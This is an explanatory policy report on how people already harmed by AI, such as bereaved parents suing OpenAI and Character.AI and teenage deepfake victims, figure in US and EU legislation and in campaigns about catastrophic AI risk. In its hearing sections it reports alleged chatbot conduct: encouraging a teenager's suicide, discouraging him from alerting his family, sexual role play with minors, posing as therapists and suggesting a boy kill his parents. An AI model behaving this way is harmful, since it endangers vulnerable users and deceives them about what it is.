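# Victims of present-day AI harm and public concern about catastrophic AI risk

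## Why campaigners link people already harmed by AI to catastrophic risk

Present-day AI harm is injury that an AI system in use has already done to a particular person, or that the person or their family alleges it has done. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a loss of human control, through misuse, accident or systems acting against human intent. Different communities used to worry about each. Some groups that care mainly about catastrophe now campaign alongside people AI has already hurt, or build appeals on their stories, hoping that sympathy for the victims will help pass rules against the larger danger.

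Bereaved parents are the best-known victims. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, in August 2025 and were still pressing for state protections a year later (CBS News, *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, 2026). Other parents have testified to the US Senate or gone to court. Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias and is among the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix counted eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in about a week of October 2026 (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

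Another group is people depicted in sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos that put a real person into a sexual scene. Many of the victims are women and girls. The harm usually starts when someone they know or a stranger online uses an image generator, so the user, the maker of the tool and the platform that carries the picture share the blame.

AI companies have trained models on the work of artists, actors and writers without asking them, and AI systems can now imitate some of their voices or faces. In October 2025, some artists joined scientists and religious leaders in calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the call. It is unclear from the signatures whether a grievance about copying led any of the artists to sign.

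No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can testify to having suffered one, and the worst kinds would leave no survivors to describe them. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk, the most extreme kind, as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", so most of its victims would be people not yet born. Road-safety campaigners can track the number of deaths and move from seat belts to car design to speed limits as it changes. There is no such count for AI catastrophe, and the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht points out in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a fall in the risk of extinction is not visible anywhere.

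Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI already in use may indirectly make a catastrophe more likely by shifting power between states, companies and citizens. Most campaigners make a political claim instead. They think attention to the harm AI already causes can win rules against catastrophic harm.

### What a named victim supplies

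For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Campaigners turned to the wider public only recently, and they now emphasize children and families. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute paid for an $8 million US advertising campaign. In one ad, a narrator wonders whether the next generation will grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates, and warns that machines cannot raise children (The National, 2026). John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, explained the reasoning to the AI policy publication Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026). He said his main concern is existential risk, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

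Cases of present-day harm give campaigners an identifiable victim, a short causal chain, someone to blame, and a demand that a court or legislature can grant. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families suing OpenAI, opened a press release with a parent's statement that OpenAI's freedom to talk to children had ended any chance of the parent talking to their own. In the Raine lawsuit, Adam's parents asked for an injunction requiring age verification, stronger safeguards around self-harm and quarterly compliance audits, according to Transformer's *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable*. By contrast, people who hear about extinction find nothing in their own lives to connect it to, which is one of the barriers that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes.

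The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says few incidents provoke outcry as readily as harm to children, especially when people believe, rightly or wrongly, that a large corporation caused the harm in pursuit of profit. In these cases, the direct link between the company and the harm is an allegation. In December 2026, the families in San Francisco did not yet know whether the law can hold a chatbot's developer responsible.

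Politicians have responded without waiting for the courts. In the week of the Raine lawsuit, Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct unforgivable, and 44 attorneys general warned the leading AI companies in a letter that they would answer for knowingly harming children. The lawsuit does not account for all of this, since Reuters had reported shortly before that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Still, few technical warnings about AI have drawn a similar political response.

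### The case for carry-over

Carry-over occurs when concern about a present-day harm raises support for frontier measures. These are rules on how developers test, secure, report on or release frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The rules are meant to address severe risks to the public.

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, from November 2025, is the best statement of the hope. People worried about children and people worried about catastrophe both want companies to test their products before release and publish the results. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, compares a chatbot to a new car seat, which nobody may use if the child flies out of it in testing. Transformer argues that similar testing, applied broadly, could also catch a model that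 helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that humans might lose control of. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, adds that rules on the design process handle unforeseen dangers better than rules on particular harms do.

Weiss also says that concern for children has made safety a subject of AI politics, where discussion had been about winning a race against China.

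Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, is more guarded. He is glad that policymakers take child safety seriously, but he fears a patchwork of laws "targeting different risks in different ways." He would prefer federal transparency and auditing requirements that cover frontier companies' safety practices, including how they handle risks to children. Adding child safety to a general audit regime is easier than expanding a ban on marketing emotionally manipulative chatbots to minors into a check on weapons risk.

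It is unclear how far the same tools can address both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. After the Raine lawsuit, the accountability researcher Deb Raji noted that OpenAI's safeguards were good in other areas, including biological risk, which made the failure more shocking. A company can therefore do well on a catastrophic risk and still fail a teenager in distress, and there is no obvious reason why the reverse could not happen. A 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, finds that the usual auditing and testing methods assume access to data that is legally and ethically off limits when the subject is child sexual abuse material. A legal duty to test, an outside auditor and a public report could plausibly be used for both kinds of risk, but the tests themselves would differ.

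Some AI policy groups now ask for roughly this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) uses the allegations against the chatbot company Character.AI to argue for safety evaluations, published results and a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm). It also cites evidence that is not about child safety, namely that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. However, its proposed rules would protect only minors.

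Supporters of carry-over also have a precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the Act back to the death of Molly Russell, whose father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Act went well beyond her case, and Parliament and the regulator have kept extending it, most recently to AI chatbots. But the extensions the essay lists all concern online content and access to it, and a rule on dangerous capabilities would be a bigger step.

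### The warning about narrow fixes

Redirection is the opposite outcome. Concern about a present-day harm leads to a rule covering only one product, use or group of users, such as age checks for chatbots, and measures on frontier AI either gain nothing or are set back.

In *AI & Child Safety*, an essay written after the Raine lawsuit, Leicht warns that he expects narrow fixes to fail even at their own aims, because children lie about their age or borrow an adult's account, and some move to worse services with fewer safeguards. His view of the Online Safety Act is quite different from the forum essay's. He says that when the Act's age checks arrived, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose sharply, and that minors drove much of the increase.

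His political argument is about salience, meaning how important people consider an issue relative to others, regardless of which side they take. "Whack-a-mole solutions gradually strip political salience from important issues," he writes. A teenager's death makes the persuasive power of chatbots visible to the public, while an age gate that prevents the most shocking cases leaves that power in place but makes the public less likely to notice it.

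On this account, developers want such a fix for two reasons. They think it will make the pressure for regulation go away, and it shifts the blame. Once a child-safety rule is in force, a company facing a new tragedy can reply that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school got around it. Leicht pointed to OpenAI's hurried plans for age detection and parental controls, and suspected that the company was lobbying for similar laws, though he offered no proof.

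Later events partly fit this argument. In 2026, OpenAI published a child safety blueprint that proposed new laws. That September, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products. Neither shows that the public lost interest, however. Eight states sued OpenAI in a single day, more than a year after it announced its parental controls. If companies hoped that narrow fixes would end the pressure, that had not happened by the end of 2026.

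Leicht still wants to use the child-safety moment, which he calls a window "too good to waste" on narrow solutions. He wants lawmakers to take up the general question of how very persuasive AI systems should treat the people who rely on them. He is unsure of the right policy but leans towards licensed private regulators who would work to safety goals that legislators set. His broader question is still some way from mass death or loss of control, and he recommends private governance more for near-term harms than for long-term risks, so a law that satisfied him might not satisfy someone who mainly fears a catastrophe.

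In his essay against building a mass movement, he also prefers separate groups speaking for young people, workers or artists, partly because a broad movement would drift towards whatever its members cared about most. In Transformer's April 2026 article, he worries about an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's grievances until existential risk drops out of the final bill. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised constituencies that take part will decide what the law contains. Both fear a law that leaves out catastrophic risk, but they disagree about whether joining a broad coalition or keeping some distance from it makes that more likely.

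### Four places to look

Carry-over is a causal claim, and it can be true at one stage of politics but not the next. The effect could appear in what victims ask for, what the public supports, what lawmakers vote for, or what the enacted law requires.

Demands are the easiest evidence to find and to overinterpret. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the parents' group Parents RISE! both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a March 2026 statement of principles for AI that serves people instead of replacing them. It is hard to tell from an endorsement which principles each group would fight for.

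Polls have a related weakness. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely US voters, who chose between opposing statements and favoured human control over AI, protection of children from manipulative systems and legal accountability for companies. A person can hold all three views without one having led to another, and a forced choice between two statements doesn't measure how much people care.

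A politician's vote is better evidence because it has political consequences, provided one checks what the bill contained on the day of the vote. The enacted text is the strictest test, because a late amendment or a carve-out (a clause that exempts a subject or product) can remove a law's substance without changing its title.

California's attempt to protect children from chatbots in 2025 shows that the four can occur separately. The Raines asked a court for regular audits of OpenAI, and Common Sense Media lobbied for a bill, AB 1064, whose original version would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit, so their demands did overlap with frontier measures. 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector, but that figure doesn't measure opinion on frontier models. Legislators passed a version of AB 1064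 without the audits, which Weiss calls "watered-down". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even that, saying it was so broad that it might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. He did sign SB 243, which requires chatbots that simulate a continuing personal relationship to remind users regularly that they are talking to a bot, as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* noted that October.

The demands made in this episode look like the beginning of concern about present harms carrying over to catastrophic risk, but the resulting legislation was a narrow fix. Calling the episode redirection would also require showing that frontier AI measures in California ended the year no better off, and the fate of AB 1064 cannot settle that.

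## The parents who testified to the US Senate in September 2025

On 16 September 2025, about a month before Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, three parents testified about chatbots to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, in a hearing titled "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called it US lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots.

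Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing with Dick Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Two experts joined the parents: Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Meta and other companies declined Hawley's request to send executives. The witnesses spoke under oath, but nobody from the companies was there to dispute what they said, so their accounts of what the chatbots did are allegations.

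### What the witnesses alleged

Matthew Raine told the senators that ChatGPT began as a homework helper for his son Adam, became his closest confidant within a few months and then encouraged his suicidal thoughts. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in the chats, six times as often as Adam did. Raine said its replies had discouraged Adam from letting his family see the danger he was in. He also said OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat competitors to market.

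Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. Garcia, a lawyer, sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google that autumn. Character.AI offers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. Garcia alleged that they drew Sewell into sexual role play and posed as licensed psychotherapists. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

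The third parent, listed as Jane Doe, had sued the same companies and was speaking publicly for the first time. Her son, who is autistic, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. She limited his screen time, used parental controls and kept him off social media, but said "he still got past it". She alleged that the app's chatbots exposed him to sexual exploitation, encouraged him to harm himself and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to the screen time limits. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified.

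In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) set out to show that the three families were not unusual. The testimony cited a national poll in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, a category that included general chatbots such as ChatGPT when used for emotional support. In an earlier survey, only 37% of parents of teenage chatbot users knew their child used one. Common Sense Media and a Stanford Medicine laboratory had also tested chatbots from accounts set up as teenagers. Meta's chatbot gave an appropriate crisis response in about one in five conversations in which testers clearly referred to suicide or self-harm. Torney said safeguards fail in long conversations because the growing chat history pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. If that is right, the fault lies in how the model works and would affect users of any age.

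Doe also said Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration, arguing that her son had accepted a contract at 15 that capped its liability at $100. Garcia said the company was withholding Sewell's last messages as trade secrets. It had also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, which the judge in her case had so far rejected. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, mentioned another defence, that a chatbot is a service and so isn't covered by product liability law. The Raines had filed their suit only three weeks before the hearing, and in December 2026 it was still undecided whether OpenAI was liable to the families suing it.

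### What they asked Congress to do

In *Questions for the Record*, his October 2025 replies to Senators Cory Booker and Adam Schiff, Raine was more specific about legislation than he had been at the hearing. The table sorts what all five witnesses asked for, in their testimony and in Raine's written answers.

| Witness | Limited to children, one product or one use | Could reach how companies build or release AI |
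|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe | A comprehensive children's online safety law | Safety testing and outside certification before release; access to a court instead of arbitration |
| Megan Garcia | Age checks that keep under-18s off chatbots | Proper testing before release; publication of the companies' own research |
| Matthew Raine | Parental controls as a bare minimum; no conversations with minors about self-harm | Withdrawal of GPT-4o unless OpenAI can guarantee its safety; mandatory safety testing, transparency and penalties |
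| Robbie Torney | Age checks; no companion chatbots for minors | Liability for harm; safety testing and reporting of failures; no federal interference with state AI laws |
| Mitch Prinstein | Reminders that a chatbot is not human; a ban on chatbots posing as psychologists; privacy protection for minors | Rules on who is liable when AI causes harm |

All five asked for something that could affect model development, though most of them had children in mind. Doe's request for testing and outside certification before release has the same form as many frontier measures, but an inspector applying her standard would check whether a chatbot sends sexual messages to a 15-year-old, and could approve a model without checking whether it helps anyone make a weapon. Torney wanted mandatory testing "particularly for platforms accessible to minors", which would allow broader testing without requiring it.

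When Senator Katie Britt of Alabama asked each witness for the one change that would make a difference, Raine said parental controls were necessary but did not address the real problem, because he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to Adam. He wanted the systems to have "some sense of morality built into them". He also argued that OpenAI had made a choice, since ChatGPT would shut down some politically sensitive conversations and the company could have made it do the same for suicide.

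In his written answers, Raine asked Congress to enforce transparency, to require the safety testing that he says OpenAI skipped, and to punish companies that gamble with children's lives. He also wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about whether he believed GPT-4o was safe. These demands concern the release of a general-purpose model that was among the most capable of its time. A regulator able to enforce them could also act on a model whose dangers had nothing to do with teenagers. But Raine wanted a guarantee of safety, which probably no developer of a general chatbot could give, and he did not say what evidence should count.

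The senators were most interested in liability. Hawley said that until the companies face a jury "they are not going to change their ways", and that reform should start with letting victims sue. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, described his AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring a federal claim against AI companies for harms their systems cause. As he described it, the bill extended beyond children and chatbots, so it would affect AI development more broadly than most of what the witnesses requested. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to look for harms before release.

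Liability is less effective against catastrophe, however, because it requires a plaintiff who can show what happened and a company able to pay. Garcia and the Raines at least had chat logs to bring to court. The damages from a disaster that killed millions would exceed what any company owns, and the threat of them would deter a company little more than the threat of bankruptcy already does.

### What the companies announced

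On the morning of the hearing, Altman published a piece on teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy. Hawley took it as a promise that ChatGPT would improve, and did not believe it. Raine was also unimpressed, telling the senators that OpenAI had admitted flaws in its systems on the day the family sued and had then asked for 120 days to think about improvements. Torney was more positive, calling OpenAI's plan for ways to contact a family during a crisis "an important first step".

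Meta had already said it was changing how its chatbots behaved with teenagers, after Reuters revealed the guidelines on "sensual" conversations and a Senate inquiry began. Torney said his colleagues could still get harmful replies about eating disorders from Meta's chatbot on 12 September, four days before the hearing. He also said that when they first shared their findings, only Meta's crisis communications team contacted them.

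OpenAI introduced parental controls soon afterwards. Raine's written answers cite a Washington Post columnist who got round them within minutes, and Raine complained that the company still treated safety as an afterthought. Leicht suspected that OpenAI hoped the controls would ease the pressure, but the Raines went on to support much stricter rules.

### Whether anyone raised catastrophic risk

No witness mentioned mass death, loss of human control or the dangers of more capable future systems. Prinstein's wording came closest when he called the replacement of adolescent friendships by chatbots "a crisis for our species". He was describing a large but different harm, that young people could lose the ability to form relationships, with lasting effects on their health.

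Raine came closer in substance. He told the senators that on the day Adam died, Altman had said in a public talk that companies should deploy AI and learn from feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked for whom they were low. People who fear a catastrophe would agree with Altman's implication that the stakes will rise as AI improves, but Raine was attacking the assumption that mistakes made now do little harm. Raine did not extend his question to future systems, though someone could use it to argue that a company that misjudged the stakes with GPT-4o may misjudge them again.

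Among the senators, only Blumenthal referred to AI risk in general. He said he and Hawley had worked on a comprehensive framework for overseeing AI because it carried "a whole range of dangers and risks" along with great benefits. The framework might cover the parents' cases, he said, but what they described "demands action on its own, as a separate issue". He was considering adding chatbots to the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill he had long promoted with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, or writing a new bill. Dealing with the parents' cases separately from the wider dangers of AI is a reasonable way to get help to families quickly.

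Speaking of earlier hearings with bereaved families, Durbin said an issue that had been "far away came close to home", which is a good description of why such testimony matters in politics. The parents' testimony in September 2025 brought the behaviour of chatbots close to home, but little else.

The parents' appeal rested on harm that had already happened, so their kind of persuasion may be hard to transfer to warnings about catastrophic AI risk. Torney wrote that chatbot harm was "not a theoretical problem". Blackburn rebuked a Meta spokesman who had dismissed one reported use of the company's chatbot as "hypothetical". Raine told Schiff that this was not an abstract policy issue, and the parents made the same point in a letter the following spring. None of them was arguing against people who worry about extinction.

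The witnesses did agree about state AI laws, which matter to both causes. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked whether any of them thought Congress should stop states from regulating AI. None did, and Raine said the technology was too dangerous for that. Garcia later signed a letter against a moratorium on state AI laws.

### The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, with Blumenthal as his main Democratic partner. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that all chatbots would also have to verify users' ages. According to Blumenthal's office, the bill would create new crimes for companies that knowingly or recklessly let minors use chatbots that produce sexually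 explicit material. Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the penalties also cover chatbots that solicit self-harm or violence.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. States could still apply their own laws if those protected chatbot users at least as well. The bill therefore would not fully preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject, and it grants part of what Torney had asked for.

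Much of the rest of the GUARD Act also comes from requests made at the hearing. Torney wanted no companion chatbots for minors, Garcia wanted age checks, and Prinstein wanted reminders that a chatbot is not a person. The bill's main provisions do not include testing before release, outside certification or published research, which were also requested. The bill is strict but fairly narrow, and Hawley presented its narrowness as a strength when he told the committee that it was a "targeted, tailored effort" to protect children and families. The same two senators have a separate bill on frontier models.

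The rival bill was introduced on 28 April 2026, two days before the Judiciary Committee was due to vote. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wrote it with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, would leave chatbots available to minors and give parents control over their use. As introduced, it would require a "family account" for any user the company knows to be under 13, and a parent's consent for any user it knows to be a teenager. Through a family account, a parent could limit a child's time with the chatbot, switch off notifications and block purchases. If a parent consented to a teenager's use but did not set up a family account, the company would have to lock the settings at their protective defaults.

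These duties depend on what the company knows. The bill counts both actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances, so a company could not avoid the duties by ignoring signs that a user is a minor. A teenager who convincingly lied about their age might still not be covered.

The parents clearly preferred Hawley's approach. *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, an Axios article, describes a letter that Matthew and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, sent to the leaders of both committees before the vote, with hundreds of other signatories. The letter did not name the CHATBOT Act, but it criticised proposals that asked only for "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support" or that left most of the burden on children and parents. OpenAI had already approved of the Cruz and Schatz bill. The parents' own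 experience also gave them reason to be suspicious. Doe had used the controls available to her and found them useless, and the Raines had not known there was anything to control because they thought Adam was using ChatGPT for schoolwork.

On 30 April, the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 at a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The parents watched from the room, and Hawley read from families' testimonials. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates objected that the bill's language was too broad, The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

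### Two committee votes and no law

On 5 August 2026 the Commerce Committee sent the CHATBOT Act to the full Senate as well. According to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the bill would also oblige companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide. Its listed supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, advocacy groups that also campaign for frontier AI measures. The parents had wanted the stricter bill, while these groups endorsed the milder one, at least in its amended form. This is a small reason not to assume that bereaved parents ask for narrow rules while groups worried about advanced AI hold out for broad ones.

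The committee's package that day also included the Kids Online Safety Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit manipulative chatbot design and stop companies from training models on minors' data. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill, reports in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the markup removed its private right of action, which would have let people sue over violations themselves. Hawley and Durbin had told the parents that the right to sue was the reform that would change companies' behaviour, but the committee advanced this bill without it.

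A similar dispute over legal duties divides the two chambers. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act contains a duty of care, but the version that the House passed in June 2026 leaves it out (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Negotiators planned to look for a compromise in the autumn. The Senate had already passed a similar bill in 2024 by 91 votes to 3, and it never became law. The 22–0 vote should therefore be read with caution, since near-unanimous sympathy for harmed children has not been enough to get even a children's bill through Congress, let alone a bill on a danger that most voters have never experienced.

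Neither chatbot bill appears to have had a vote on the Senate floor by early December 2026. Hawley and Durbin returned to the right to sue on 16 November, when they introduced a bill to stop companies from using advance arbitration agreements in cases where a minor was harmed online. Doe had described this obstacle fourteen months earlier. They introduced the bill in connection with a hearing about Roblox, a gaming platform, where the main testimony came from survivors of child sexual exploitation. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that another bill from the two senators, which would make it easier for abuse victims to sue online platforms, was in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. Durbin, who was due to retire in January, urged Congress to pass it in the closing days of the session.

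## Deepfake victims, the Take It Down Act and the EU ban on nudification apps

Congress passed a law for another group of young victims a year before the parents' chatbot bills left committee. Nudification apps use AI to generate a realistic nude image from a photo of a clothed person. In October 2023, a boy at Elliston Berry's high school in Aledo, Texas, used one on ordinary photos of her and several friends, and the fake nudes spread on Snapchat. Berry was 14. That same month, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had made fake nudes of them too, and Francesca Mani, also 14, decided to speak publicly about it.

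Mani thought her school had punished the boys far too lightly. She and her mother, Dorota, asked schools to adopt rules on AI and urged New Jersey and Congress to pass laws. Berry's family mainly wanted the pictures taken down. Her mother, Anna McAdams, spent months asking Snapchat to delete them, and Senator Ted Cruz has said the company acted only after his office intervened, almost nine months later.

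Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House ran out of time, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. Melania Trump then took up the cause. She met both girls at the Capitol in March and brought Berry as her guest to the president's address to Congress. The Senate passed the bill again without opposition, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

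Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaign for measures on frontier AI, ran a joint campaign for the Take It Down Act and for the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue. Encode's *Coalition Letter* announcement calls the campaign an "unprecedented alignment" of child safety advocates, anti-exploitation experts and technology policy specialists. The alliance might help both groups in later campaigns, but the Take It Down Act contained nothing on frontier models.

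### How the Take It Down Act works

The Act has two parts, as Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains. One creates crimes for individuals and the other creates duties for platforms. A case can involve both:

1. Someone knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. This is now a federal crime, and Latham & Watkins, a law firm, confirms that it includes AI-made images. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime.
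2. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed notice. It identifies the image, explains in good faith that the publication was not consensual, and gives contact details.
3. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A platform that follows the process is safe from claims over the removal even if the image turns out to have been lawful, according to ZwillGen, another law firm.
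4. If the platform fails to act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat the failure as an unfair or deceptive practice. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the agency announced in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it had begun enforcing the duty that May.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the short deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material, since the Act gives the person who posted an image no formal way to contest its removal.

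The duties apply to "covered platforms", which the Act defines mainly as any site or app that "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content" (quoted in Nelson Mullins, 2025). Sites that make a business of hosting non-consensual intimate images are also covered. If Berry's case happened today, the boy who shared the pictures would be committing a federal crime, and Snapchat would have two days to remove them. The company behind the app that made the images would have no duty under the Act unless it also hosted them. The Act also doesn't punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it private.

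App makers can be sued under existing laws, and San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several nudification sites in 2024. But the Take It Down Act does not regulate how companies train, test or release image models, which probably made it easier to pass. Meta and Snap endorsed it. Removing an image on request costs a large platform little, and companies that only build models had no reason to oppose the bill.

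The Act is a narrow fix, and it did what Berry's family had wanted. There is less reason to think it used up political will that would otherwise have gone to frontier measures, because no federal frontier bill was close to passing in 2025. Its success also didn't make its main sponsor, Cruz, keener on regulating AI. Within weeks of the signing, he was leading a Senate effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

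### What the EU ban covers

The European Union went further and targeted the tools that make these images, after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network, X, got Grok to digitally undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted. Members of the European Parliament called in January for a ban on such tools, and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said it was looking into it (BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026)). No single victim became the face of this ban the way Berry and Mani had in the United States, and the outrage was instead about how many women one product could humiliate in a few weeks.

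The Commission investigated X that month under an existing EU law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* points out that a separate nudification app may escape that law. Lawmakers therefore turned to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and added two bans to its short list of prohibited practices, one on non-consensual intimate material and one on child sexual abuse material.

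Since 2 December 2026, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market if they intend it to produce such material, or if it foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble to the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and account for the ways users can be expected to get around them. Someone using an AI system breaks the rule only by using it for the forbidden purpose, so producing an image by accident is not a violation.

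For adults, the ban covers realistic sexual or intimate depictions of identifiable people who have not given explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons, or images that show no intimate parts and nothing sexually explicit. Companies may still develop a system that can generate prohibited images, because the ban applies only when they market or deploy the system.

The EU rule on safeguards is the part most like frontier AI regulation. It applies to general-purpose systems such as Grok as well as to apps built for abuse. Developers must predict how people will misuse their systems, reduce the risk before release and correct failures afterwards. A regulator worried about biological weapons would ask for much the same, but the EU rule covers only sexual material.

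Companies that violate the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Soares's *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. On 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but operators who ignored the deadline may also ignore a fine, especially if they are based outside the EU.

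### Whether lawmakers traded the ban for a delay

The ban came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments whose main purpose was to postpone parts of the AI Act. The Act's "high-risk" rules require testing, documentation and human oversight for AI used in areas such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus delayed the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and moved those for regulated products to 2 August 2028.

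Critics saw the popular ban on nudification apps as cover for the rest of the package. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, describes the delay as the main goal of the negotiations and warns against using "a headline ban" to make deregulation look protective. It also objects that lawmakers bypassed the AI Act's existing procedure for adding prohibited practices, which allowed time for consultation.

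Official announcements did present the delay and the ban together. The Commission welcomed the deal of 7 May 2026 under the title *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, and the full headline also mentioned the apps. But the order of events doesn't suggest that lawmakers needed to accept the delay in return for the ban. The Commission had proposed the package on 19 November 2025, before the Grok scandal (ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026)). Parliament's own negotiating position in March 2026 included both the ban and fixed dates for the delay (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement), so there is little sign that Parliament had to be won over.

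Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped lead the negotiations, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers had seen a gap in the law and that the Omnibus was "an opportunity to address that". When Parliament approved the final text in June, he said negotiators had agreed to "a limited change on machinery products" and "secured an outright ban" on the apps (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The change exempted AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime, and EDRi calls it the central battleground of the final talks. McNamara's June statement sounds more like a description of a bargain than his earlier one, though he may just have been listing results. If negotiators did exchange anything for the ban, it was more likely the machinery exemption than the delay.

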